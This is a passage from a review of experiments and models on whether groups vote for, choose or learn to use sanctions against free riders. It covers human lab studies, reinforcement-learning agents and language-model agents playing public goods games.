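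Applied to the data from Brown, including the later sessions, this works out as follows. In groups that chose the fine, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Supporters made up 53% of the population, so the corrected average is

0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 61%.

Under an imposed fine, 48% cooperated. The remaining effect of about 13 points was statistically significant overall, but it narrowly missed significance in the original sessions alone. The method also assumes that people vote independently of their groupmates. If like-minded people end up in the same groups, as they often do in real communities, part of the bias remains.

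Dal Bó and colleagues then looked for the effect in a task without a social dilemma. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up numbers, with the internet available as a distraction. They worked in groups of three for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, with the pay scheme chosen by majority vote or by the computer. Students paid per answer solved 47.8 problems when their group had chosen the scheme and 41.0 when the computer had. Correcting for who had voted for the scheme reduced the difference from 6.8 problems to 3.5, which was no longer significant.

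Perhaps voting helps when people's best choice depends on what others will do. That was true at Brown, but at York nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work, so people had nothing to coordinate. However, the York estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a modest effect on effort.

Later work has confirmed only part of the Brown result. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* reports a follow-up in which people who had initially not wanted the change responded strongly when it was adopted democratically. At Brown, it was the supporters who responded. The difference matters because a benefit confined to supporters would do little to increase cooperation among a reluctant minority. Two experiments are not enough to establish which pattern is typical.

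The review *A Dividend of Democracy* covers experiments in which free riding remains profitable after a group has adopted a rule, as it did with Tyran and Feld's weak fines. Many of them find that people cooperate more under a rule they have chosen, but others find no difference, and the review concludes that the benefit of voting is not an established regularity. It suggests that voting could help by selecting groups that are already cooperative, signaling what members intend to do, or motivating them to comply. The selection effect would disappear if an authority imposed the same rule on all groups, including those that would have rejected it.

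The people who live under a rule are often not the ones who voted for it. *Inherited Institutions* studied this by passing a rule on to a second generation of players, who learned how the rule had come about but not how well their predecessors had cooperated. In the first generation, groups cooperated more under a rule they had chosen than under the same rule imposed at random. In the second generation, the earlier vote for the rule no longer raised cooperation, but newcomers whose predecessors had rejected the rule cooperated marginally less than those who lacked it by chance. A group whose members change would therefore have to rely mainly on the fine itself, unless it lets newcomers vote again.

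## How voters learn which institution pays

Newcomers who get a vote may never have played under the rule on the ballot. In the running example, they need to compare 30 tokens a round with an enforcer to the 20 tokens left once contributions have collapsed, but nobody starts out knowing either figure. A voter who can't work them out has to learn them from rounds played under each rule or from watching other groups. Both sources can mislead, because early rounds tend to make punishment look worse than it is. Earnings under punishment tend to be lowest in the first rounds, as Fehr and Gächter found, whereas groups without it tend to earn the most then because contributions haven't fallen yet. A group that rejects a rule also produces no further evidence about it.

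### People who could watch both rules at once

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, gave people unusually good evidence. Groups of 12 played 30 rounds. Before each round, every player joined one of two communities and then played a public goods game with whoever else had joined it. Players could contribute up to 20 tokens, the multiplier was 1.6, and everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, players simply kept these. In the other, they could spend them on each other: a token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. After each round, everyone saw what the players in both communities had contributed and earned, as well as each community's average over all previous rounds. (Piedrahita and colleagues' language-model agents play a version of this game.)

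If everyone in a community contributes everything and nobody spends anything on sanctions, each member earns 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. The results for the original 84 participants were:

| | Community with sanctions | Community without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
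| Average earnings, before round 5 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| Average earnings, after round 5 | 47.1 | 41.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

People who joined the community with sanctions contributed more from the start, but they initially earned less than people in the community without sanctions because they spent so many tokens imposing sanctions and lost so many receiving them. Later, the threat of sanctions was mostly enough to keep contributions high, and by the last round they earned almost the maximum of 52 tokens.

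Copying higher earners can't explain how cooperation began in the community with sanctions. Players who did only that would have left in the first few rounds, and there would have been no cooperation for others to discover later. Some people must have stayed or joined while they were losing money by doing so. About a fifth of the high contributors there also paid to punish low contributors. Simulated imitators of the kind Sigmund and colleagues studied don't accept early losses in this way, so they have to rely on random switches of strategy instead.

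Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. They set three conditions in advance for the last round: at least 75% of players had to choose the community with sanctions, that community had to have a majority in significantly more than half of the groups, and its members had to contribute and earn more than the other players. Five of the seven labs met all three. In Oxford only 64% of players chose the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more.

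The initial reluctance did not replicate. Across the seven labs, 58% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and no lab's players significantly preferred the other community. But the early loss appeared in every lab, with members of the community with sanctions earning 8 to 11 fewer tokens than the others in the first round. In Valencia, they did not overtake the others until after round ten. So people don't necessarily avoid sanctions, but they do have to go through a period in which choosing them seems to be a mistake.

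If the original groups had voted before the first round, most of them would not have found this out. When each of 12 players votes for sanctions with probability 0.37, sanctions win a majority only about 11% of the time, so the other groups would have played without them. When people can choose which institution to join, a minority can try a rule while the majority watches. A majority vote binds everyone, which helps once people know which rule is better, but a group then sees only one rule at a time. Hilbe and colleagues avoided this problem in Kiel by having every group play ten rounds under each authority before choosing, which is probably one reason their ballots went so well.

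Voting and moving between groups can also work together. *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, by Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, reports an experiment in which people started in one of two groups with different preferences, and could move between the groups and vote on whether their group had sanctions. Compared with people in a setting where the experimenters set up sanctions in only one group, those who could vote sorted themselves more efficiently, earned more, had less unequal earnings and moved less often. Over time they tended to vote for sanctions. Presumably they moved less because they could get sanctions without leaving the group that suited them.

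Newcomers can also learn from people who have already finished. Gürerk (2013), in *Social learning increases the acceptance and the efficiency of punishment institutions*, found both effects when people were shown a "social history" of earlier play. The table above suggests why. Players who had seen only the first round would compare 39 tokens with sanctions to 44 without and avoid sanctions, whereas players who had seen the last round would compare 51 with sanctions to 42 without. The history has to be long enough, though, because a record of only the first four rounds would have confirmed the wrong choice.

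### What voters remember and whom they can observe

*Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (Vasconcelos, Dannenberg and Levin, 2022) presents a general model in which individuals learn from their own experience and by observing others, though limits on memory and information may restrict what they learn. They vote for or against a costly punishment institution, either in a group ballot or by moving to a group with the institution they prefer. The model varies both the scale at which people decide and the scale of the public good. Under certain conditions, these voters can adopt costly punishment and keep it.

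In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, members of the community with sanctions earned about 6 tokens a round less than members of the other community for the first four or five rounds, then about 6 tokens a round more. A voter who averages all rounds since the start would therefore need until about round ten to rank sanctions first, while one who remembers only the last two or three rounds would do so sooner.

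But a short memory makes it harder to keep the rule. Suppose the four agents in the running example abolish their enforcer while all of them are still contributing. In the next round each earns 32 tokens instead of 30, so a voter who compares only the last two rounds concludes that abolition raised earnings. Contributions then fall, and after a while everyone earns 20. A voter who still remembers earning 30 can tell that something has gone wrong, but the others will think 20 is normal.

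Observing other groups matters because a bad first impression can be permanent. If a short trial of a profitable rule goes badly in 30% of groups, their members vote against the rule and never try it again. A group that overrates a rule, by contrast, adopts it and soon discovers the mistake. Majority voting does little to correct a bad first impression, because all the members lived through the same trial. If five voters had each learned from a separate trial, a majority of them would be wrong about 16% of the time instead of 30%. If each group could also see the trials of three other groups, all four results would be bad less than 1% of the time.

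### When the voters are only some of those who benefit

Better information doesn't help if the rule really does leave the people voting on it worse off. This happens when the group that votes is smaller than the group that shares the public good. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this mismatch an existential threat to punishment institutions because it creates incentives to free ride that voters cannot avoid.

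Two groups of four are enough to show it. All eight agents share one pool, again with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so a contributed token now returns 0.2 to everyone. Each group votes separately on whether to pay 2 tokens a head for an enforcer, who makes all of that group's members contribute but has no power over the other group. Without an enforcer, agents contribute nothing. A member's earnings are then:

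| | The other group has an enforcer | The other group has none |
|---|---|---|
| This group has an enforcer | 30 | 14 |
| This group has none | 36 | 20 |

Each member loses 6 tokens if its own group adopts the rule, whatever the other group does. Both groups therefore vote against it and earn 20 tokens, although they would earn 30 if both adopted it. This can happen even when the votes are unanimous and the voters are fully informed. Punishment has solved the dilemma within each group, but the groups now face the same dilemma with each other.

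In general, if m of the N agents who share the pool vote together, adopting the rule pays when

1.6 × 20 × (m/N) > 20 + 2.

The left side is what each voter gets back from its own group's contributions, and the right side is the voter's contribution plus the fee. The voting group has to include more than about 69% of the agents who share the pool. A single vote among all eight agents would meet this condition, and the rule would pass unanimously.

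Learning from others makes matters worse here. If only one group has an enforcer, its members earn 14 tokens and can see the others earning 36, so anyone who copies the more successful group will vote to abolish the enforcer. Seeing what others earn would otherwise correct a bad first impression, but here it misleads voters, because they are comparing two groups in the same round and the group without an enforcer gains at the other's expense. Voters need to compare rounds in which every group had an enforcer with rounds in which none did, and they may never have played a round in which every group had one.

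The voting group can also be too large. If twelve agents vote and pay the fee but only four of them share the pool, the other eight lose 2 tokens each and can outvote the four who would gain 10.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that existing experiments largely confirmed their model's main predictions. The same reasoning fits the difference between two of the classic experiments. In Gürerk and colleagues' game, each community had its own pool, so people who avoided sanctions also gave up the contributions that sanctions produced. In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, outsiders shared the members' pool, and three volunteers usually refused to go ahead without the fourth. Voting with one's feet over a shared pool is the extreme case of the mismatch, because each voter binds only itself and m is 1. But matching the scales isn't enough. The communities in Kiel also had separate pools, and most people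 who voted with their feet there still began with the less profitable authority.

Many environmental problems have this structure. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* names pollution, global warming and overpopulation as problems in which some people benefit without contributing, and no electorate covers everyone affected. The risk of a disaster may change the calculation, though. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything unless both groups in the example adopt the rule. A group that expects the other to adopt it then votes in favour, because adopting yields 30 tokens and refusing yields an average of 3.6. A group that expects the other to refuse votes against, because adopting yields an average of 1.4 tokens and refusing yields an average of 2. The two groups therefore face a coordination problem, which they can solve if they trust each other.

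In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025) model local institutions for a global resource at risk of this kind of failure. A group creates an institution only if enough of its members agree, and the members then vote on whether it will reward or punish.

### Voters who can see the future

Giving voters foresight is one way to get past the early losses. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) does this in a simulation that separates a "political game", in which agents set a rule, from an "economic game", in which they live under it. The paper presents the simulation mainly as an illustration of how to model institutions.

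In the economic game, each agent has 10 units. Cooperators put 1 unit into a common pot, free riders put in nothing, and everyone shares twice the total. Agents can't change their strategy, but those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. At the start, 5% of them cooperate and the fine for free riding is zero. In the political game, agents vote each generation on whether to replace the current fine with a new one, drawn at random around a typical size. Each agent votes for the fine that will earn it more in the long run, and the majority decides. The program then enforces the fine by randomly selecting as many punishers as there are free riders. Each punisher loses some units, and each free rider loses twice that amount.

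Foresight matters because a fine can lower everyone's earnings before it raises them. In a large population with 5% cooperators and no fine, a free rider earns about 10.1 units. Suppose the agents then adopt a fine of 1.2, which costs a punisher 0.6. On average, free riders now earn about 8.3 and cooperators about 8.5. Cooperators will spread because they earn more than free riders, but everyone is worse off than before. Voters who judged the fine by what they had earned under it would repeal it at once. Currie and colleagues' agents keep it because they can predict a population of cooperators, each earning 11.

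In the 100 simulation runs, the fine typically stayed at zero until a randomly proposed fine put cooperators ahead immediately and would also leave free riders, who were still the majority, better off in the long run. Cooperation then spread through the population. Occasionally the cooperative majority accepted a fine that let the number of free riders grow again until a later vote corrected the fine.

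The model also leaves out the problem of who will punish. An agent that the program selects has to punish and accept a lower payoff, even if it is a free rider itself, so nobody can be a second-order free rider. Currie and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people lack such accurate foresight, but they defend the voting rule as a stand-in for the discussions that small groups might have. Their agents vote on the same game that they all play, so the mismatch of scale can't arise either. The model shows that, in principle, a majority of free riders can vote for a fine that ends free riding, provided they know what it will do.

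### Learners that can or cannot single each other out

Reinforcement learners have no foresight beyond their estimates, so they can learn from a penalty only if it shows up in their own rewards. Tcaci and Huyck, in *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, show how much depends on whether agents can respond to each other individually. They compare two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three or more agents. In one, an agent chooses separately whether to cooperate with each of the others. In the other, it makes a single choice per round that applies to all of them. Tcaci and Huyck call these choices votes, but the agents are deciding whether to cooperate, not voting on a rule.

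They put one Q-learner in a group of agents that played tit-for-tat, which means copying what the other agent did last time. When agents had only one choice a round, a tit-for-tat agent cooperated with a probability equal to the share of the others that had just cooperated. Over the last 50 of 5,000 rounds, the Q-learner cooperated this often:

| Number of tit-for-tat agents | Separate choices | One choice per round |
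|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 24 | 92% | 12% |

The payoffs help explain the table. When everyone cooperates, an agent earns 3 points, and defecting once raises this to 5. With separate choices, the partner defects in return, and the Q-learner loses 3 points in the next round. With one choice per round and 24 partners, each partner becomes only 1/24 less likely to cooperate, so the Q-learner loses an average of 0.125 points in the next round. This loss shrinks by about 4% a round, and over all later rounds it also adds up to 3 points.

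So a defection brings the same total penalty in both versions, but in one the penalty comes at once and in the other it is spread over dozens of rounds. For an agent that values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, cooperating is worthwhile if γ is above 0.67 with separate choices. With a single choice, γ has to be above 0.89 with 4 partners and 0.98 with 24. The agent also has to recognise that a small loss many rounds later is due to its own defection. Tcaci and Huyck found that remembering three rounds instead of two and giving great weight to the future could help. With both changes, Q-learners cooperated about 72% of the time in a game with one choice per round.

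In a public goods game, each agent's contribution benefits everyone, so the others can't punish a free rider by withholding their own contributions without also hurting one another. Fining the free rider restores the direct and immediate response that a learner needs, which is an argument for institutions that fine individuals.

Learners can also come to agree on whom to punish without voting. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent trains a classifier to predict what the group will disapprove of and earns a bonus for punishing in line with the group. One of the methods that Tang and colleagues used for comparison also gives this kind of bonus. The classifier and bonus make the agents' punishment consistent, but the bonus rewards agreement with whatever norm the group already has, so it gives agents no reason to find out whether another norm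 would earn them more.

### Reinforcement learners that vote on a fine

Few studies seem to have let reinforcement learners vote on a sanction. Bühren and colleagues did so, and their learning rule shows why their agents needed such a long trial before the first vote. For each institution, an agent keeps an estimate of the reward from every possible contribution. After a round, it replaces the estimate for the contribution it made with the reward it has just received. It lets its estimates for the other contributions shrink slightly, and it occasionally copies another agent's last choice. It doesn't learn from its votes directly. Instead, it values an institution at

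sum over all contributions of (probability of choosing the contribution × its estimated reward),

and the higher this value, the more likely it is to vote for the institution.

An agent therefore judges a rule by how well it currently plays under it. The simulation's payoff formulas, applied to a group of selfish agents, give these values on the scale the agents use:

| | No punishment | Mild fine | Severe fine |
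|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone still contributes at random | 83 | 45 | 3 |
| Everyone has learned what pays best | 67 | 28 | 80 |

At first, the severe fine looks bad to the agents because they contribute at random, and almost every contribution falls short of the full 100 tokens and is fined. Having no punishment looks good because these random contributions are far higher than those the group will settle on without punishment. Agents that voted at this point would reject the severe fine, even though it serves them best. After 1,500 rounds under randomly chosen institutions, the agents rank the severe fine above no punishment and vote accordingly.

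Agents with other preferences learned to choose other rules. Agents that cared somewhat about the group as well as themselves chose the mild fine 78% of the time and earned 144 tokens a round. Those with stronger social preferences chose no punishment 80% of the time and earned 148, close to the maximum of 150. Both kinds of agent contributed nearly everything under the rule they chose, so a heavier fine would have cost them more in fees than it earned them.

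People had much less time to learn in the experiment that the simulation imitates. Groups of five, matched by how much they had contributed in an earlier game, played 24 rounds and voted every four. When they didn't know what their groupmates had contributed in the earlier game, their votes reduced most groups' earnings, and they hardly learned from their mistakes. Groups given that one extra round of information learned to choose institutions that helped them, perhaps because low contributors knew from the start that they could not count on each other.

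Learning would be harder in a mixed group. With the simulation's payoffs, four agents who contribute everything under the severe fine earn only 100 tokens each if the fifth keeps free riding and paying the fine, the same as they would earn if nobody contributed and there were no punishment. The four could therefore learn that the rule doesn't benefit them because a single member doesn't respond to the fine.

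### Rules trained on rewards and rules trained on votes

In other studies, a learning agent sets the incentives instead of voting on them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent that could raise or lower the players' rewards in two-player dilemmas. The planner calculated how a change in rewards would affect the players' next learning step, and chose changes that would raise their total reward after that step. It first learned to reward cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it switched to punishing defection, because punishing the few remaining defections required smaller changes in total than rewarding all the cooperation. The changes it needed shrank towards zero. In some games the players kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off, but in others they needed it permanently.

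*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) trained a reinforcement learner to design a rule that people would choose in a majority election, whereas Baumann and colleagues' players had no say. The rule set how to pay out a common fund to the people who had contributed to it, in groups with equal and unequal wealth. The learner's rule sanctioned free riders.

A payout rule can do this without an enforcer. When three of the four agents in the running example contribute, the pool holds 96 tokens after multiplication. An equal split gives each agent 24 tokens and leaves the free rider with 44. If the rule pays out in proportion to contributions, each contributor gets 32 tokens and the free rider keeps its original 20. (This is a simplified example, not the rule that the learner designed.) Each contributed token then returns 1.6 tokens to the agent that gave it, so the dilemma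 disappears, and three of the four agents would vote for the change immediately. Contributors lose nothing early on, as they would with a fine, which should make a proportional payout easier for inexperienced voters to accept.

When a learner is trained on votes, the rule it proposes depends on what the voters have understood. Most of Kamei and Tabero's individual players wanted a fine of zero, even though it cost them money, so a learner rewarded for winning their votes would have offered them that fine.

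## Whether language-model agents choose and use sanctions

The voters and learners described so far mostly needed experience before they favoured a sanction that benefited them. A language-model agent already has a disposition from its training, so it might accept sanctions before it has seen them work, or avoid them regardless of their results. Experimenters can test this by letting each agent choose individually rather than by group vote.

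### A choice between two groups

Gürerk and colleagues ran a game in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of this game with the same payoffs. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 additional tokens sanctioning one another, and each token spent on punishment removed three from its target. Without punishment, each agent earned 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

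Before each decision, an agent read the rules, its own record of the last five rounds (including the reasons it had given) and an anonymous record of what the agents in both groups had done and earned. The agents could not talk, and the program renumbered them every round so that nobody could build a reputation. The averages were:

| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
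|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
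| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four are conventional models and the rest are OpenAI's reasoning models. People in the original experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, so Llama's groups ended up contributing about as much as the human groups.

Llama's agents chose sanctions in 523 of 525 decisions (99.6%) over five runs. At least 33 of their 35 first-round choices were therefore for sanctions, before they had any record of what each community earned. Most people in the original experiment, by contrast, avoided sanctions until they could see those earnings.

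Some agents may also have joined the group with sanctions for a reason unrelated to sanctions. Both groups must have received the second 20 tokens, because otherwise o1-mini's agents, which chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, could not have averaged more than 37.6 tokens, and they averaged 39.8. But Piedrahita and colleagues describe these tokens as an endowment for members of the group with sanctions, and a reworded version of their prompt gives the same impression. A model that understood the prompt this way would have joined that group to get the tokens, at least until the game record showed that both groups received them.

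### Rewards in place of punishment

People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and three of the four conventional models rarely punished.

A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, so it costs the group nothing. A punishment destroys 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without any punishment, average earnings would therefore be

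40 + 0.6 × average contribution,

and the shortfall from this figure shows roughly how much the agents punished. GPT-4o's agents earned 48.1 tokens out of a possible 48.2. Llama's fell 4.4 tokens short, which is about one punishment token per agent per round. If the ratio in the table counts tokens, they must also have spent around 18 tokens each on rewards, nearly everything they had. At high effort, o3-mini's agents lost more than 10 tokens a round to punishment. They contributed more than the same model did at low effort, yet earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

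Rewards can deter free riding if they depend on contributions. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20, so the prospect of losing 18 tokens in rewards would be enough to stop it. But no Llama agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer in any of the five runs, so we don't know whether the others would have withheld rewards from a free rider. Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or merely favour friendly interactions. Their data can't settle this, because a group of steady contributors would behave the same way in either case.

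### Whether reasoning causes free riding

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. Their best evidence comes from o1-mini agents, which increasingly avoided the group with sanctions as their contributions fell. One agent wrote that free riding was the best way to maximise its own gain when there were no sanctions.

The other reasoning models, all from one company, fit the claim that reasoning causes free riding less well. o3-mini's average contribution rose with each effort setting, whereas it should have fallen if reasoning itself caused free riding. At medium effort, its agents always chose sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer. At high effort, 66% of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30% were 5 or fewer, a split that the average doesn't show. The researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of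 o1-preview. Because the seven copies of a model in each game react to one another, a single run is closer to one observation than to seven.

GPT-4o sorted the agents' stated reasons into categories. When choosing a group, the conventional models and o1-mini mentioned maximising payoffs equally often, in about 94% of cases. When deciding how much to contribute, the conventional models mentioned encouraging cooperation in 92% of cases, compared with 28% for o1-mini. These stated reasons may not be what produced the agents' decisions.

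The prompts also asked agents to reason about the best strategy without saying what goal it should serve. The researchers deliberately omitted the goal to see what the models would do without one. An agent that free rides in these conditions may be pursuing its own payoff, or it may have interpreted the task as an exercise in game theory.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured how much a stated goal matters to five newer models. Their game has no sanctions. Six copies of a model hold 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a probability that the rules announce. When this probability is zero, paying in loses money and protects nobody. The researchers tried their original prompt, which says the group "must" reach the target, then a neutral version,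 and then the neutral version with a statement that only the agent's own final cash payoff matters to it. At zero risk, each agent paid in an average of:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
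| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language changed little, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated payments by Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's by almost three-quarters. Without the stated goal, an experimenter might have concluded that all three were committed cooperators. Huynh and colleagues did not test telling agents to care about the group, so it is unclear whether any stated goal would have an effect or only a selfish one.

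Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. In Affonso's later tests, cooperation fell across generations of one company's small models and rose across another's, which suggests that a general statement about reasoning models would soon become outdated.

Reasoning may instead make a model follow whatever incentives it faces. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, more than accepting any lower offer would. Of twelve small models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, used the correct threshold. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in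 more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it had memorized the human result.

This result comes from one small reasoning model in a bargaining game. If the pattern holds more widely, reasoning models would free ride when nothing stops them and contribute when a fine makes free riding unprofitable.

### Adding punishment to the game

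Agents in Piedrahita and colleagues' game can escape punishment by joining the other group. Teo removed this option by adding a punishment stage to the running example's four-player game. After seeing the contributions, an agent could assign each groupmate up to ten punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

Teo interprets the models' play through level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores how the others think, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to players one level below. Suppose each player picks a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. People's guesses spread over several levels, whereas each Qwen 2.5 model in Teo's tests mostly guessed one or two numbers.

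Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Extra punishment per token the target contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

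In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. The last column helps explain the difference. A positive number means that agents who contributed more also received more punishment, which gives them a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly directed punishment at low contributors. If the figures count points, each token withheld from that model's group drew a quarter of a point of punishment. This took away 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 tokens gained by keeping the token. Contributing therefore earned slightly more on average, but the agents did not contribute more.

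The 1.5B and 14B models punished high contributors even in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Among people, such antisocial punishment is partly revenge. In later rounds, Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

The printed punishment prompt may account for some of this. It lists the current round's contributions but not who has punished whom before, so an agent may have had nothing to retaliate for. It also doesn't repeat that contributions benefit the whole group. A small model given three numbers and asked to assign points might simply give more points to larger numbers. Teo warns that the targeting results change considerably with the wording and need replication, and that the program recorded any reply it couldn't parse as zero punishment.

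Teo kept the payoffs the same but called the sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", to separate the sanction's cost from the associations of the word. The harsher labels did not consistently lower contributions, and Teo concludes that the economic cost of sanctions caused the decline. The experiment does not establish this, because it varied only the label. The label also mattered a good deal for individual models. The 14B model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points", a larger difference than the 2.2 tokens attributed to the punishment stage. With "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any punishment. Testing the effect of cost would require making punishment free or having it remove fewer tokens.

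Bin Tareaf ran the same game with other small models and got a similar result. Making punishment available lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The typical model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on punishment, so the average agent lost 10 tokens, counting both what it spent and what others' punishment took from it. The models that punished most also saw the largest falls in contributions. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf takes this as evidence that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. But the comparison across models doesn't show whether the punishment or the fall in contributions came first, so falling contributions could also have provoked the punishment.

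### Learning during a game or repeating a disposition

An agent can change its contributions without having learned which contributions earn more. For example, an agent that always copies the previous round's average contribution will vary its play without considering its earnings.

Piedrahita and colleagues' additional runs give little evidence that payoffs guided the agents. Llama contributed about 94% of its endowment at multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, and also when a punishment token removed only 1 token instead of 3. o1-mini contributed 4.0 tokens at a multiplier of 1.2 but only 1.4 at 2.5, even though each contributed token returned more at 2.5. Each variation had only one run. Describing the game as a community project affected o1-mini more than some of the payoff changes did, reducing the share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer from 69% to 46%.

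Language-model agents sometimes change how much they cooperate when the best choice has stayed the same, so the change alone does not show that they are adapting. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs and fell near the end of the game. However, in their prisoner's dilemma they multiplied every payoff by the same factor, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Late defection can also be a remembered habit. When Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating gave the higher payoff in every round, including the last, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

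Scripted partners make a model's choices easier to judge, because the experimenter knows the best reply. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* grouped one model with five programmed players who always paid 4 units, so the pool reached its target without the model's help. Gemini stopped paying once the target was met, and Claude nearly did. Qwen3-235B paid another 8 units on average after that and Grok another 16, all of it wasted. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while the risk of losing everything, alone or combined with the type of partner, explained at most 5%. For an agent that always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation.

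Most of these models respond to what others do, but not much to what is at stake. Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers asked in separate calls which of two strategies would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they paid almost the same amount in the game whatever the risk.

The same method could test whether an agent learns from sanctions. One agent would play with scripted groupmates who always contribute the same amounts but follow one of three rules for punishment. Under the first, they would fine free riders more than the 12 tokens gained by free riding. Under the second, they would never punish, and under the third, they would fine contributors. The prompt would state the agent's goal but not the groupmates' rule. An agent pursuing its own payoff should learn to contribute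 under the first rule and to stop under the other two, and it should adjust its contributions if the rule changes halfway through. An agent with a fixed disposition would contribute the same amount throughout. Comparing agents that have a record of past rounds with agents that don't would show whether the record affects their choices.

Testing whether agents learn which institution to choose would require a game in which joining the group with sanctions lowers earnings, for instance because scripted members punish everyone. An agent that learns from its earnings should leave that group after a few rounds. If Llama's agents stayed, their 523 choices of sanctions out of 525 in the original game would be better evidence of what the model remembers about such experiments than of what it can learn from one.

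## Electing the agent who punishes

Members can elect one member to do all the punishing, instead of voting for a fine or joining a group where everyone can punish. Unlike a fixed fine, which leaves nothing to decide once adopted, an elected enforcer decides every round whom to punish and how severely. If the enforcer favours its friends or does nothing, the group's remedy is to elect someone else.

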